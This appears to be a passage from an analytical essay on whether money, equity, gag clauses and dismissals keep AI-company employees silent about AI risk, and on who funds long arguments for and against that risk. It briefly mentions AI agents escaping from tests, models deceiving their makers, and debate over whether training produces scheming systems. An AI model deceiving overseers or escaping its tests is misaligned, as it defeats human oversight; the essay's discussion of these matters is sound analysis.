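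The reliability of the 82% figure depends on how many people Movchan questioned and how it found them. If it used an online panel, "AI worker" could include anyone who ticked a box, from a laboratory researcher to a chatbot salesman. If it posted a link on social media, people with a grievance would have been the most likely to click. A marketing agency also gains publicity from a striking number, whereas a university team gains less and usually describes its sample in detail. Without those details, the 82% isn't an estimate of how common silence is at any particular kind of company.

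Another answer in Movchan's survey is a reason for caution. According to Mousicos, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. That is about twice the share of AI Impacts' respondents who wanted a slower pace in December 2024, even though slowing down is a much milder demand. The incidents of 2026 may have changed many minds, but it is at least as likely that Movchan reached an unusually worried group.

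The question was also broad, covering concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a programmer who doubted a sales demonstration and said nothing would count among the 82%. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. Some of those who kept quiet therefore probably believed that AI is less powerful than advertised, which is a reason to doubt the risk case. The survey also didn't compare AI with other industries, and many people in banks and hospitals keep quiet in meetings because they fear their managers.

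## Testimony from employees about speaking and staying silent

AI staff who explain why they kept quiet, or why they later spoke out, mention shares they hadn't yet earned, contracts, the risk of dismissal and the influence they would lose at work. Each of these can produce a silence effect, and there is a documented case of each. This evidence is therefore firmer than the Movchan survey's 82%, though it comes from far fewer people.

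### Shares that an employee could lose

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 with a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left after four months, about two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

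Unvested equity makes it more expensive for employees to resign or do anything that might get them dismissed. It doesn't forbid them to speak, but it gives a worried employee a reason to wait. Some of her shares are nearly always about to vest, so each quarter she has a sensible reason to put off leaving. Mills notes that the researchers who had left Google over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. If some of them delayed for the money, their warnings still reached the public, but late.

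Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and they would lose value if governments acted on his warning. But his sincerity doesn't make the warning accurate, and he didn't claim to have uncovered misconduct. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was afraid of what the pressure to race would do later.

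One proposed remedy is to stop paying safety staff in shares. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a forum post from September 2024 or earlier, points out that nearly everyone at an AI company holds shares, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. The shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so the people responsible for raising the alarm would lose a lot of money by doing so. A commenter added that the change looks easy to make, so outsiders could learn something from whether companies make it.

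Suppose an evaluator holds $3 million of unvested shares and thinks a new model is too dangerous to release. If she persuades the company to hold it back and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $150,000. If she keeps objecting in public and the company dismisses her, she loses the whole $3 million. Monthly cash pay would remove both losses. A cash bonus due in two years would remove only the smaller one, because she would still forfeit the bonus if she were dismissed. So when she is paid matters more than whether she is paid in cash or shares.

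Cash pay might also lead the most capable people to avoid evaluation work, or to take it only if they already distrusted the company. Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, and an evaluator paid in cash would have watched her colleagues become rich while she didn't. Many evaluators would also bring shares from earlier jobs, as Coxon did. The proposal makes most sense for the few people who can block a release, and it would do little for an ordinary engineer deciding whether to publish an essay.

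### Contracts that forbid criticism

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement could lose their vested equity, a harsher penalty than losing unvested shares. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise, so nobody outside knew how many former employees had signed. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

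A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about such contracts. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. They asked the companies never to forbid criticism about risk, and complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

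Google kept a similar clause in some British contracts for two more years. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries and told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that she wasn't allowed to criticise the company for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said he had objected to it in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

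Their former colleagues then looked at their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984". Two current employees spoke to the Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that the two asked the paper not to name them because they feared action from the company. One said that talking to the public is often the only way people find out about AI's harms.

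Google made two concessions. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and on 3 November a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extend it beyond employment. According to IBTimes UK, the company didn't say whether it would amend existing contracts, and new staff still can't disparage Google while they work there. One of the unnamed employees doubted that the ban had ever been enforceable and said, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

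The clause forbids criticism of the company, which is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes it as stopping staff from sharing what they know about the dangers of AI. A DeepMind researcher can say that AI might kill everyone, as several have done under their own names, but would take a legal risk by saying that Google is careless about it. The contracts therefore suppress evidence about particular companies more than they suppress the general argument for AI risk. They would also restrict an employee who wanted to say that Google exaggerates what its models can do, which is a common reason for doubting the risk case.

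The dispute shows that a gag clause can worry people who care about extinction. But Liguori and Kirsch, the two named people who broke it, had other concerns, and neither resigned over catastrophic risk.

### Dismissal for sharing information

In early October 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had dismissed three safety researchers for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site relaying the Wall Street Journal's reporting, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI did not identify the organisation or the information. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked like "they're firing whistleblowers".

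Outsiders can't yet tell which of these accounts is right. Any company would object if staff passed secrets to an outsider, and some of what OpenAI's safety researchers know would help its competitors or a hostile government. But a safety researcher who thinks her employer is ignoring a danger may have no one else to tell. The three dismissed employees had all signed the July letter on pacing AI development under their own names, and Wang had added a comment about the companies' incentives. More than 300 of their colleagues also signed it and kept their jobs, so the signatures alone probably don't explain the dismissals.

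The dismissals can silence other employees even if they were fully justified. Hardly anyone else knows what the three shared, so employees can't tell exactly what OpenAI allows them to share, and a cautious researcher will share much less than that. She may cancel a conversation with an outside evaluator that the company would have allowed.

Confidentiality restricts the facts employees can share but not the arguments they can make, and an essay about whether AI is dangerous mostly needs arguments. But the case for AI risk rests partly on experiments, and the most relevant recent ones take place inside the companies. An employee can therefore write that she is worried, but she can't always explain why.

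### Influence and standing among colleagues

Some worried employees say nothing in public because they want to keep their influence. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* describes a March 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy. Gladstone's researchers spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and some of these employees shared worries they hadn't made public. One said that their lab lacked adequate means of containing a human-level AI that it expected to build soon. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of the employees expected to lose their say in important decisions if they went public.

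That motive can exist without shares or contracts. A researcher who fears a catastrophe and believes she can reduce the danger from inside has an unselfish reason to keep quiet, and she would have it at a charity too. Money makes the reason easier to accept, because she also keeps her pay by staying. She may not be able to tell how much each motive contributes.

The views that earn an employee standing differ between laboratories. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz finds the technical staff at Anthropic unusually serious about the dangers, but he has also met people there who think that all the problems are prosaic and that Anthropic will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. Coxon told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. Where these views prevail, an employee can talk freely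 about danger as long as she concludes that her employer should stay in front. Coxon drew the opposite conclusion, and several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns.

Prestige can also protect employees who speak out. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers, who are also among the best paid, criticise their companies' strategy online and often get their way. OpenAI has backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring this about. The company said its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi adds that executives were also reacting to public anger, so the staff may be claiming too much credit.

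Higher pay doesn't necessarily make employees more likely to stay silent. A junior engineer with one valuable grant has a lot to lose and is easy to replace. A famous scientist may have more money at stake, but her company is afraid of losing her, and she may already have enough money. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin makes the same point about whole companies. He thinks they respond to staff objections because they fear that people will conclude they are the bad guys and go elsewhere.

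### The July 2026 letter and what a signature costs

The largest body of testimony from current employees of AI companies is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. The employees wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

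The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the total had passed 1,200 by the next afternoon, and Willison later gives 1,324.

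These numbers look different when compared with the number of people who could have signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes figures that Andrew Trask calculated on the evening of 28 July, using the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
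| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The staff numbers are the least reliable part of these estimates. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,000 at the end of 2025, and 350 signers would be nearly 9% of that. The company has grown since, so the true share is probably between 3% and 9%. DeepMind's share is, if anything, too high, because some of the Google signers work elsewhere at Google, for example in Google Cloud. All of these shares also count recruiters, lawyers and sales staff among the people who could have signed. Mowshowitz thinks that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

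Signing was a relatively safe way for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to speak publicly about AI risk. Anthropic supported the letter, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it. OpenAI also endorsed it, and Altman said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About three-quarters of the first 1,134 signers worked for the two companies. Some may have signed before they knew their employer would approve, but few are likely to have expected trouble, because the chief scientists of both companies were on the list.

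Signing the letter probably took more nerve at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day the letter appeared, Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed. Zhao's signature gave the other 61 Meta signatories some cover, but they were still disagreeing with the man who controls the company.

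Anonymous signatures give a rough measure of the fear that remained. On the first day, 267 signers, or 24%, withheld their names. By a rough count of the list, the proportion was about a third at Google, a quarter at Anthropic and a little under a fifth at OpenAI. The Next Web and Mowshowitz don't name Google among the companies that endorsed the letter, and some of its British staff were under the lifetime ban on criticism. Either fact might explain Google's higher proportion. Six of the 13 signers of the June 2024 letter, which no employer had helped to write, were anonymous. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but a higher proportion is what we would expect if an employer's approval makes people less afraid.

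The 267 anonymous signatories are also the closest thing to direct evidence that some employees keep their views to themselves. Without the anonymous option, most of them would presumably not have signed, and up to a quarter of the expressed support would have disappeared. Fear of their employer may not be the only reason they chose anonymity, since some people dislike attention from strangers online.

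Signing the letter carried little risk, so a signature is weak evidence of courage, and the letter's wording also makes it weak evidence that the signer believes the case for AI risk. Nate Soares, of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, complained that the opening sentence, which says a better future "is not guaranteed", was a strange way to report that experts put the chance of destroying civilisation anywhere from 2% to over 90%. He also thought outsiders would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from their tests, while signers could privately mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but approves of it, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior people. The drafters therefore said less than they might have in order to get more people, and more senior ones, to sign, which an author writing alone doesn't have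 to do.

Only 70 of the first signers added a comment, and many of the comments are a sentence or two long. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said it was "an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Swante Scholz, at Google, worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. Several others were much less alarmed. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Jeremy Hadfield, at Anthropic, didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Joe Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, linked to his long essay on restraining AI development. Nearly all the other signers gave no argument that a reader could check.

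### Interviews and leaks

The videos Palisade Research published at frominside.ai come closer to argument because the speakers explain their views at some length. Palisade recorded 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania described them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of the 12 from Anthropic, said he left because AI needs real government oversight.

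Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, safety teams were overrepresented, and most of those who agreed to take part had something to say. Its staff also broadly agree with Coxon. The videos therefore can't show how common such views are. However, Nanda's 10% matches the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, so his opinion seems less unusual than his willingness to state it on camera.

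Asked whether talk of danger is marketing, Mary Phuong, also at DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her pay gives her a reason to make AI sound impressive and a reason to make it sound safe, so a viewer who discounts her testimony has to decide which bias to correct for. Neither company pays Irving any longer, and he takes a harder line. He told Reuters that the companies overstate how much this is a coordination problem, and that one of them could simply stop.

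Unnamed employees have gone further than named ones. In November 2026 Axios reported on disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* summarises the report. Staff were arguing about whether to release the newest models, and some wanted development to stop immediately. Several feared that executives had lost touch with the danger and would put profit first. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers would be able to deceive them, and that many current safety methods would then fail.

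Disputes like these are a good reason to doubt that the companies can keep their staff quiet. The number of people involved is harder to interpret, because reporters look for conflict, and two dozen people are about one in a thousand of the staff in the LinkedIn table. The sources' anonymity fits what the DeepMind employees said about retaliation. Industry money may do more to stop such people from giving their names than to stop them from talking, and readers give anonymous claims less weight.

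### What whistleblower laws protect

Britain has the clearest rule against gag clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of a list of failures, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. The Act sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator. A DeepMind researcher who reported a dangerous test result to a regulator would probably be protected, but one who told a newspaper that Google was reckless might not be, and she would find out only after a tribunal had heard her case.

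California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, bars companies that build the largest models from punishing employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The law covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it doesn't protect warnings to outside nonprofits. If the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed did what the company alleges, these protections probably wouldn't help them.

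In the European Union, the general whistleblowing rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. American federal law protects people who report securities fraud, which could matter more now that Anthropic has published 93 pages about its risks and sold shares based on that document. But most of these protections still depend on somebody breaking a law, and much of what worries AI staff is legal, as the signers of the June 2024 letter pointed out.

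Whistleblower laws protect employees who disclose facts about a failure. They do little to protect an engineer who writes an essay arguing from public evidence that AI is likely to end in disaster, or that this idea is confused, because she discloses nothing. Unless her opinions have some special protection, her employer can still treat her as an embarrassment.

### The people whom testimony misses

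Kokotajlo, Coxon, Liguori and Kirsch are unusual, because most people who dislike something about their employer neither resign nor give interviews. Their accounts show that the pressures exist, but not how many others gave way to them. Of the roughly 26,000 people in the LinkedIn table, about 25,000 didn't sign the July letter, and each of them might have disagreed with it, been too busy, never received it or been afraid to sign. We therefore can't infer from the signatures whether hidden worry is widespread or almost absent.

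Resignations like O'Callahan's at Google also leave fewer people inside who would object next time. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in the same week as the three dismissals and published an essay calling for a stronger safety culture. He joked that such resignations had become a cliché. According to Mowshowitz, Robinson isn't very worried about extinction and was complaining about more ordinary carelessness.

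All of these people wanted to express more concern than their employers liked. This is what one would expect if AI jobs discourage warnings, as in the industry reply. But employees can also have reasons not to voice doubts about the risk case. At Anthropic, the chief executive writes essays about catastrophe and many of the best-known researchers have signed a letter about it, so an employee who thinks the danger is fanciful would be contradicting the people who decide her promotion. At a company whose value depends on the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful, saying that progress is about to stall may be even less welcome. An anonymous signer at Meta did write that people had exaggerated the security abilities of the newest models, but as an aside in a comment supporting the letter.

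No one knows how many employees doubt the danger but stay silent. The lack of famous cases is weak evidence that there are few, because the usual ways of collecting testimony are designed for worried employees. Whistleblower laws protect reports of danger. Palisade interviewed people who mostly shared its fears. A reporter can sell a story about an engineer who thinks her employer may kill everyone, but not one about an engineer who thinks it won't. Sceptics also have less reason to give up shares or friendships by speaking, because if they are right, nothing terrible follows from their silence.

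The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps insiders who are thinking of speaking up, is trying to reach employees who have said nothing. Its founder's team talked to more than 100 governance researchers and surveyed staff at the leading developers about what holds them back, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI describes an anonymous survey of staff at DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about their concerns and how they disclose them. It promises not to rank the companies, so respondents have no reason to make an employer look good or bad. It also recruits in ways that let it check that respondents work there, which is more reliable than an open link. Adding a question on whether respondents have ever held back the opinion that the dangers are overstated would show whether employees feel pressure in both directions.

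## Who writes the long arguments, and who pays them

Anyone who publishes a long argument about AI risk under their name can usually be traced to an employer and a source of money, whereas an employee who keeps quiet leaves no evidence. The industry reply depends on industry money reaching the people who write these arguments, and the best-known texts offer a direct way to check.

Five of the long arguments make the case for AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the case into six steps, from the claim that powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070 to the claim that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a bestselling 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did mostly technical research until about 2022 and now describes its job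 as raising an alarm (MIRI 2025). *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, is a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Alexander, who rejects the theories that companies stage the alarm, has therefore written for one side of the debate himself. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* responds to common objections one at a time. It is by Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for work behind modern AI. The fifth text is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*.

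The other five are rebuttals, at least in part. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023. David Thorstad, a philosopher, has written dozens of posts on his blog, Reflective Altruism, about risks he considers exaggerated. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* in 2024, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. The most recent, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), is by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate all valuable work.

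| Text | Date | Employer when writing | Source of money | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, power-seeking report | April 2021 | Open Philanthropy | The same | Joined Anthropic in November 2025 |
| Bengio, reply to objections | July 2024 | University of Montreal | University salary | Founded LawZero, a safety nonprofit with philanthropic funding, in 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI Futures Project, for most of the authors | Donors | $4.5 million in new funding by September 2025 |
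| Yudkowsky and Soares, book | September 2025 | MIRI | MIRI's donors | $10 million for MIRI from Moskovitz in early 2026 |
| Amodei, essay | January 2026 | Anthropic | His own company | Two more essays in 2026 |
| Andreessen, essay | June 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | His own firm | Helped fund Leading the Future |
| Thorstad, blog | From 2023 | An Oxford research institute, then Vanderbilt University | Academic salary; no known pay for the blog | Still a philosophy professor |
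| Belrose and Pope, essay | February 2024 | EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory (Belrose); Oregon State University (Pope, a doctoral student) | Company and philanthropic gifts; university | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, essay | April 2025 | Princeton University | University; a Columbia University institute published it | Renamed their newsletter after the essay |
| Barnett and colleagues, essay | November 2025 | Mechanize | Their own start-up | – |

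Ten chosen texts can't show what share of rebuttals any kind of money supports. Picking five from each side produces an even table whether the overall ratio is two to one, as in the invented example, or fifty to one. Fame also affects which texts get chosen. Many people read Andreessen's essay because they had heard of him, while an equally long rebuttal by an unknown lecturer might have had forty readers. But a few cases can disprove a general claim, such as that people with a stake in AI never write careful rebuttals, and they can show how an author got the time to write.

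### Where the careful rebuttals come from

University salaries supported most of the rebuttals written without company backing. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton and Kapoor was a doctoral student there, and their essay continues their research on what AI can't do. They argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. On this view people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, and governments should build up society's ability to absorb shocks instead of planning for a sudden superintelligence. Neither foundations nor AI companies have much reason to pay for that argument, so it came from two people with university posts.

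Thorstad's blog is closer to spare-time work. Vanderbilt employs him to teach and publish philosophy, and blog posts earn a philosopher little credit for either. Several of his posts examine Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith gave his six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps hold. Multiplying them gives about 5%, though he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. A critic can lower the 5% to about 0.5% by arguing that just one step is ten times less likely. Thorstad concentrates on the claim that AI systems with flawed goals would seek power over people, and finds little argument for it.

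Belrose and Pope attacked a different part of the risk case. Some people expect training to produce schemers, meaning AI systems that behave well only until they can safely stop, because far more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honest. Belrose and Pope applied the same reasoning to ordinary machine learning. Far more mathematical functions fit a network's training examples and then give nonsense on new ones than fit the examples and also get new ones right. By this reasoning, trained networks should fail on new data, but they usually succeed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, defended this part of the risk case, replying that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued for counting the internal settings of a network that would produce each behaviour, which does predict success on new data.

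The philanthropists who fund arguments that AI is dangerous have also funded, mostly by accident, people who rebut those arguments. All three founders of Mechanize used to work at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, Coefficient Giving gave the nonprofit about $13.3 million between June 2022 and March 2025, just before the three launched their company. Thorstad began his blog while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute and Belrose's laboratory also had large grants from Open Philanthropy. Few people know the arguments well enough to dispute them in detail, and one of the easiest ways to learn them is to work with people who find them convincing.

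Open Philanthropy has also deliberately paid for disagreement. It asked about a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report. One reviewer, Soares, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 75%, and another, Thorstad, put it below one in a million. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI, and six winners shared $225,000. Most of them, including Pope, argued that the danger was smaller or further off than its staff believed. No AI company is known to have spent as much on written rebuttals. Still, the sum is only about a thousandth of what philanthropists probably give to work on AI risk in a year, and the contest didn't prompt all of the winning essays, since some were written before it opened.

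### Two rebuttals by people with a stake in AI

Only one short section of Andreessen's roughly 7,000-word essay is about extinction. He calls the fear a category error because, he writes, AI is mathematics and code and isn't alive, so it can't want to kill anyone. He doesn't address the usual reply, that a chess program isn't alive either but still picks the moves that beat you, and that a system trained to achieve things could treat people as obstacles in the same way. He then turns to motives and says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". This is a version of the imbalance claim, and it comes from a wealthy investor with a large financial stake in AI.

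A year later, Bengio made the opposite charge, that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and company lobbyists with money at stake. Both charges may accurately describe who is speaking, but neither shows that the speakers' arguments are wrong.

The essay by Barnett and colleagues is shorter, at about 3,000 words, and much more careful. It quotes Yudkowsky and Soares at length and answers them in order. Their book relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet nobody could have predicted from this that we would love ice cream, and the book argues that training will likewise leave an AI with goals its makers can't foresee. Barnett and his co-founders reply that natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly.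 They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, because a person raised where everyone believes that lending at interest is wrong will probably believe it too.

They also reject the book's claim that engineers will have only one chance to get the goals of a superintelligence right. They argue that AI systems will pass through a middle stage in which they can resist control in some situations but not others. Microsoft is in that position now, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Engineers could find and fix faults during that stage, as they have between versions of the model behind ChatGPT. Finally, they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by chatbots as support for their theory and dismiss good behaviour as an act, so no observation could prove them wrong.

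Readers quickly found weaknesses in the essay. One pointed out that engineers adjust a network's connections only through a crude scoring rule and a simple recipe for updating, both of which would easily fit into a genome, so engineers' control may be no finer than evolution's. Another said that an AI could be dangerous without alien goals, because a superintelligence with one ordinary person's selfish goals would be alarming enough. Barnett and his co-founders also complain that there is no standard statement of the risk case to answer, although Carlsmith had set one out in six numbered steps four years earlier. Events since then could support either side. AI agents have escaped from tests without doing lasting harm, as one would expect in the middle stage, but that stage is reassuring only if the repairs work, and there were several escapes in 2026.

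Many readers were more interested in the founders' company than in their argument. One found it hard to read the essay in good faith because the authors ran an AI company, and would have been more open to the same points from researchers or philosophers who didn't. The person who first shared the essay objected that only one comment so far had addressed its substance. If this reaction is typical, a company that paid for a rebuttal would get little for its money.

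One of the founders conceded that he stood to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky did, but said he had been arguing against the risk case in hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. That fits a selection effect, in which people who doubt the danger are the ones willing to found such a company. It doesn't rule out that his financial stake has affected his beliefs since then.

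### Why unconvinced experts may not write

The same founder stated the opportunity cost more plainly than anyone else in the table. He thought an hour spent building Mechanize would probably do more for his net worth than an hour spent writing against the risk case. He wrote anyway because he thought hardly anyone else both knew the arguments well and worked to speed AI up. An engineer with the same opinions but a weaker sense of mission would have spent the hour on the product.

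A rebuttal also takes longer to write than it seems. Authors have to choose which version of the risk case to answer and read a large, informal literature, and they can still expect to be told that they answered the wrong version. The founders of Mechanize responded to a bestseller and were told that they should have answered the best version of the case. Universities give professors little reward for this work. Computer scientists earn promotion with new methods or results, not with long explanations of why someone else's prediction is mistaken. Philosophers are better placed, because criticising arguments is an ordinary part of their job. Thorstad has turned part of his criticism into a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively.

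Some sceptics also think that a long answer would dignify the idea. Barnett and colleagues say that outsiders too easily dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders, and that they tried to give the pair a fair hearing. But they were also wary of debating at length a theory that they think has no meaningful evidence behind it. An expert who feels this strongly will reply with a joke or a single sentence. Yann LeCun, who shared Bengio's prize and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has disputed the danger mainly in interviews, social media posts and public debates, many of them with Bengio. His views are famous, but he has given readers much less to check step by step than Carlsmith has.

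Bengio complains that much of the reassurance he hears rests on gut feeling, and that the confident people who give it don't back it up with an argument he finds persuasive. We would expect this if able sceptics had better things to do, but also if there were no good arguments on their side, so counting rebuttals can't tell us which explanation is right. The quality of the few that exist is better evidence. Belrose and Pope's essay and *AI as Normal Technology* are both serious enough that someone who accepts the risk case should have an answer to them, which makes it more likely that other good rebuttals have gone unwritten.

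### Pressures on people who write the risk case

People who make the risk case for a living also have reasons not to change their minds. When readers accused Mechanize's founders of motivated reasoning, another commenter replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which they said pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If the two men announced that the danger was small, their donors would presumably leave. Defenders answered that both could earn as much elsewhere. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, and an AI company would pay him more than MIRI does. Yudkowsky's case is less clear, because few employers would pay that much for his skills.

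Yudkowsky answered that a donor had anticipated the problem and given him a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. In 2001, when the plan was to build AI as fast as possible, he told the institute's main supporter that making it safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s, he gave up on finding a technical solution in time. MIRI survived both changes, but he had become more worried each time, so they don't show how donors would respond if he became less worried.

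Donors have given generously to groups that publish alarming texts, though usually after publication. Five months after *AI 2027* came out, AI Futures Project (2025) announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that Tallinn finances, and $3.05 million from private donors. It has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, about what it thinks should happen. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors and a matching grant brought in $3.4 million, against a target of $6 million. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift was about 61% of the total.

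Moskovitz's gift counts against the worry that donors with AI shares will avoid funding anyone who wants development to stop. He and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, yet they have funded MIRI, which says that nobody should build what Anthropic is trying to build. But an institute with 350 modest donors can risk offending any one of them, and after accepting $10 million from Moskovitz, MIRI can no longer risk offending him.

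Dependence on a few funders is common across the field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for that year at about $34 million for 89 organisations, with 86% of the money going to AI. Epoch AI lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about 50 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it that month. Epoch's work is mostly measurement, and its former staff include some of the sharpest critics of the risk case, so a dominant funder doesn't always get agreement from the people it funds. An advocacy organisation would find it harder to disappoint its main funder.

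An essay from September 2023, *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers*, describes these pressures from inside effective altruism. Junior jobs in reducing extinction risk sometimes paid within 30% of for-profit salaries, far above normal charity pay. The most influential organisations had spent years raising the status of such careers with fellowships, travel and introductions to well-known people. People who agreed with the consensus faced fewer questions than those who challenged it. The essay quotes a warning from William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that applicants have a reason to believe "whatever will help them get funding". These incentives can recruit a student who never carefully weighed the arguments for the risk, and five years later she has a career based on them.

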